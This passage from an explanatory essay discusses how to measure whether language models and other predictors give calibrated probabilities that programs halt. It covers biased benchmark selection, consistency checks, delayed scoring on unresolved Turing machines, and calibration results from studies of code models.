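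Counting every unresolved program as non-halting gives 6%, the lowest share possible. A time limit can similarly confuse slow programs that would have finished with programs that never halt. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) used 33,822 C and C++ programs, of which 5,101 are labelled "timeout error", a label that could apply to either kind.

A better approach is to choose some of the unresolved programs at random and spend much more effort on them. Suppose the researchers choose 40 of the 240 and find that 5 halt and 25 never do, while 10 remain unresolved. Between 12.5% and 37.5% of this sample halts. If the same is true of all 240, between 30 and 90 halt, which narrows the range for the share of the whole population that halts to between 9% and 15%. The small sample adds a further percentage point or two of uncertainty at each end. The choice must be random because the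 programs that look easiest to settle may halt more or less often than the rest.

### Programs with labels are a selected group

Benchmarks need correct answers, so they usually leave out unresolved programs. Each C program that Sultan and colleagues used comes with an expected verdict, so some person or tool must have settled it. For the smaller test in *CWM*, the Meta team translated C programs into Python and discarded those whose labels no longer held after translation. A good score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a predictor would do on programs that nobody has been able to settle.

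In the census of five-state Turing machines, about 26.7% of the machines settled by general-purpose methods halt, compared with 2.2% of the 8,252 left over. A predictor that had learned its base rate from the settled machines would have overestimated the others' chance of halting by a factor of about 12.

A similar selection occurs in studies of generated code. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) wanted to predict which lines of a generated program would need editing, so they needed a working repair for each faulty program. GPT-4o solved 822 of their 1,775 programming problems. They found repairs for 546 of its 953 failures and left out the other 407, nearly all solutions to problems from one difficult collection. This raised the share of correct programs from 46% to 60%. A predictor that gave every program a 46% chance of being correct would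 be calibrated on the full set but look underconfident on the programs they kept.

Selection matters more if a predictor's errors depend on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same is true of predicting termination, a model could be underconfident on a benchmark and still be overconfident about unresolved programs.

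### Tests that need no answers

Some errors are visible in the credences themselves. As noted earlier, the credence that a program halts within T steps must not fall as T grows or exceed the credence that it ever halts. Suppose a predictor gives these credences for one program:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| Halts within a thousand steps | 0.30 |
| Halts within a million steps | 0.42 |
| Halts within a billion steps | 0.35 |
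| Ever halts | 0.40 |

The credence for a million steps is higher than both credences listed below it. If the predictor has to trade at these prices, a bettor can sell it a $1 share in "halts within a million steps" for 42 cents and buy from it a $1 share in "halts within a billion steps" for 35 cents. The predictor then loses $1.07 if the program halts after more than a million steps but within a billion, and 7 cents otherwise.

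The predictor should also give the same credence to different versions of one program, such as copies with renamed variables or with two instructions swapped that don't affect each other. The tester has to produce these versions through changes known to preserve behavior, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. If a change slows a program without affecting whether it halts, the credence that it ever halts should stay the same, but the credence that it halts within T steps may differ.

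Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed tests like these for forecasts of world events, along with a common measure of how bad a violation is. Applied to two versions of one program with credences p and q, the measure is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

V is the reduction in total log loss that the predictor is guaranteed if it replaces both credences with a suitable common value. If one version gets 0.70 and the other 0.45, the common value is about 0.58, and using it for both lowers the total log loss by 0.066 whether or not the program halts. A gap of the same size gives a larger V near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.99 have a V of 0.057, compared with 0.010 for 0.50 and 0.60.

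Another of their tests compares "and" and "or" claims, and we can apply it by combining two programs, A and B. One new program runs A and then B, so it halts only if both do. A second runs A and B in parallel and halts as soon as either does. The credences for the new programs must have the same total as those for A and B, because the same number of programs halt in each pair. If a predictor gives 0.6 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.4 to the first combination and 0.8 to the second, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2. At those prices, a bettor who buys shares in A and B and sells shares in the combinations, each paying $1 if its program halts, gains 10 cents whether or not A and B halt.

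Language models often fail such tests on world events. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when V was at least 0.01, which is about the value produced by forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for the same event. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini gave inconsistent forecasts for 56% of the rephrased questions. In 27% of the pairs where one event implied another, it gave the first event too high a probability compared with the second.

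A predictor can pass all the tests described here without being accurate, for example by giving 0.5 to every claim. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones usually had better Brier scores, but the strength of the relationship varied widely. For rephrased questions, the correlation was 0.57 on the prediction-market questions and only 0.13 on questions based on news articles. When they corrected a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the violations they targeted decreased, but the model's accuracy did not reliably improve.

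A violation proves that at least one credence needs changing, but not which one. The tests are therefore most useful for rejecting predictors, including on programs whose outcome nobody can determine.

### Tests that wait

Another option is to record a model's credences about open cases now and score them when someone settles the cases. This also ensures that the model hasn't seen the answers in its training data. Paleka and colleagues prepared such a test for world events, with 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that will have answers by the end of 2028. Testers can check the forecasts for consistency now and score their accuracy once the answers are known.

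The six-state Turing machines whose halting is unresolved would suit this test. Researchers removed hundreds of them from the unresolved list between April and October 2026, so a predictor that had recorded its credences in April could already be scored on many machines. Testers would have to fix the list of machines in advance and report a range of possible scores for those still open on the scoring date. They should also group machines that follow the same rule, because one proof may settle them all and would otherwise count as many separate successes.

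The first cases to be settled are still a selected group. Testers can avoid this problem by asking a question that will have an answer for every machine on a fixed date. For each machine, the predictor could assign probabilities, such as 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, to three possible outcomes by the end of 2028: someone has shown that the machine halts, someone has proved that it never halts, or the question is still open. Exactly one of these will occur, so testers can score the forecast for every machine.

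These forecasts also limit the credence that the machine ever halts. It must be at least 0.05, because a machine shown to halt does halt, and at most 0.40, because a machine proved never to halt doesn't. But the test partly measures how well the predictor forecasts research progress. A predictor could do well by using information about which machines researchers plan to study, even with little information about how those machines behave.

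### What studies of code models measured

None of the studies described here measured calibration on termination itself. Sultan and colleagues treat a model's share of "unknown" answers as a sign of calibration, but that share doesn't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They also left systematic tests on rewritten programs for future work. The closest evidence comes from studies of related tasks, such as predicting the next line a program will execute, classifying defects or judging generated code.

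These studies usually measure a model's confidence that its own answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, this gives a credence in each answer, so 90% confidence in "runs forever" means a 10% credence in halting. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

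How researchers obtain the confidence makes a large difference. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write Python programs for 100 tasks and compared several methods of estimating whether each program was secure:

- When they asked the model for a probability in a separate request, the average ECE ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, depending on the model.
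- When they used the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote, the ECE was about 0.80. They could do this for only two of the models.
- When they generated 20 programs per task and used the share that passed the security tests as the confidence for each, the ECE was almost zero.

The last result is true by construction, because the confidence was calculated from the test results themselves. All 20 programs for a task also get the same confidence, so it can't be used to distinguish the secure ones from the others.

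In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to predict how code runs and to give the probability that each answer was right. They then asked each model to imagine that its answer was wrong and reassess the probability. After that, they had a fresh copy of the model judge the answer without seeing the earlier conversation. Neither extra step helped consistently. When Qwen3-14B predicted whether a line of code would run, reassessment worsened its Brier score from 0.048 to 0.285.

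The best model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, had a Brier score of 0.027 when predicting outputs on one benchmark. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.232 when predicting which line would run next, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50% confidence. Predicting the next line is closer to predicting termination, since a loop ends when the program stops returning to the loop's first line.

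DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, generally did better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern outside programming, where reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. All the models in these studies are much older than the best models of late 2026, so the size of their errors may no longer be typical.

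### Recalibration and new data

Researchers can often reduce calibration error sharply by correcting a model's stated confidence. A common method, Platt scaling, makes this correction with an S-shaped curve fitted to answers with known outcomes. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.38 to 0.05 for the confidence measures that were informative enough to be useful.

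If a confidence measure contains no information about which answers are correct, Platt scaling gives nearly every answer a confidence close to the base rate. The ECE is then close to zero, but the predictor has no resolution. This seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study by Wang and colleagues. When the model predicted the next line, scaling improved its Brier score from 0.764 to 0.136, mainly by lowering its confidence to reflect that it was usually wrong. The scaled confidences were still no better than giving every answer the same probability.

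*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports the same problem with confidence scores based on a model's whole answer. More detailed scores gave better results after scaling.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured whether recalibration helped people decide which answers to trust. They tested seven models on defect classification, where the possible labels included "timeout error". One of CodeBERT's uncertainty measures had an expected calibration error of 72%, which recalibration reduced to 0.1%. But the recalibrated measure was still much worse than other measures at separating right answers from wrong ones. A correction that keeps answers ranked in the same order of confidence can't change which 100 answers a user would accept first, so it can't reduce the errors among them.

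There is only weak evidence on whether such corrections still work when the data changes. Wang and colleagues fitted their correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, and Rathnasuriya and Yang also fitted and tested theirs on separate parts of the same dataset. Neither experiment tested a correction on a different kind of program, where Wang and colleagues warn that it could lose its effect or introduce new errors.

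Siddiq and colleagues did change the data, but they compared the models' original confidences without recalibrating them. Moving from short, self-contained tasks to patches for real software projects greatly increased the ECE:

| Model | Self-contained tasks | Software projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 |

Their other tables give different figures, but the error increases for every model there too. Part of the increase comes from how they labeled the patches. If a project failed to build with a patch, they couldn't test the patch for security holes, so they counted it as insecure. They attribute between 45% and 82% of the increase to these build failures, depending on the model. Labeling patches this way resembles counting every unresolved program as non-halting, although a patch that doesn't build is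 useless in any case.

Gros and Devanbu trained a small model to estimate which lines of code would need editing. It also showed some ability to find errors in ordinary text when they rescaled its probabilities for the new data. This suggests that a model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones may carry over better than its calibration. But in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of wrong answers in programming, mathematics and medicine, and found that when a detector trained on one subject worked on another, this didn't guarantee that a detector trained on the second would work on the first.

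A direct study of termination would need many programs to be informative. Under the scoring rule that Sultan and colleagues used, a model should answer "terminates" only if its credence is above about 94.1%. Suppose a model gives this answer for 500 programs with 95% confidence, and 475 of the answers are right. The share of right answers would typically vary by about one percentage point by chance, so this result wouldn't show whether the model's true success rate is above the threshold.
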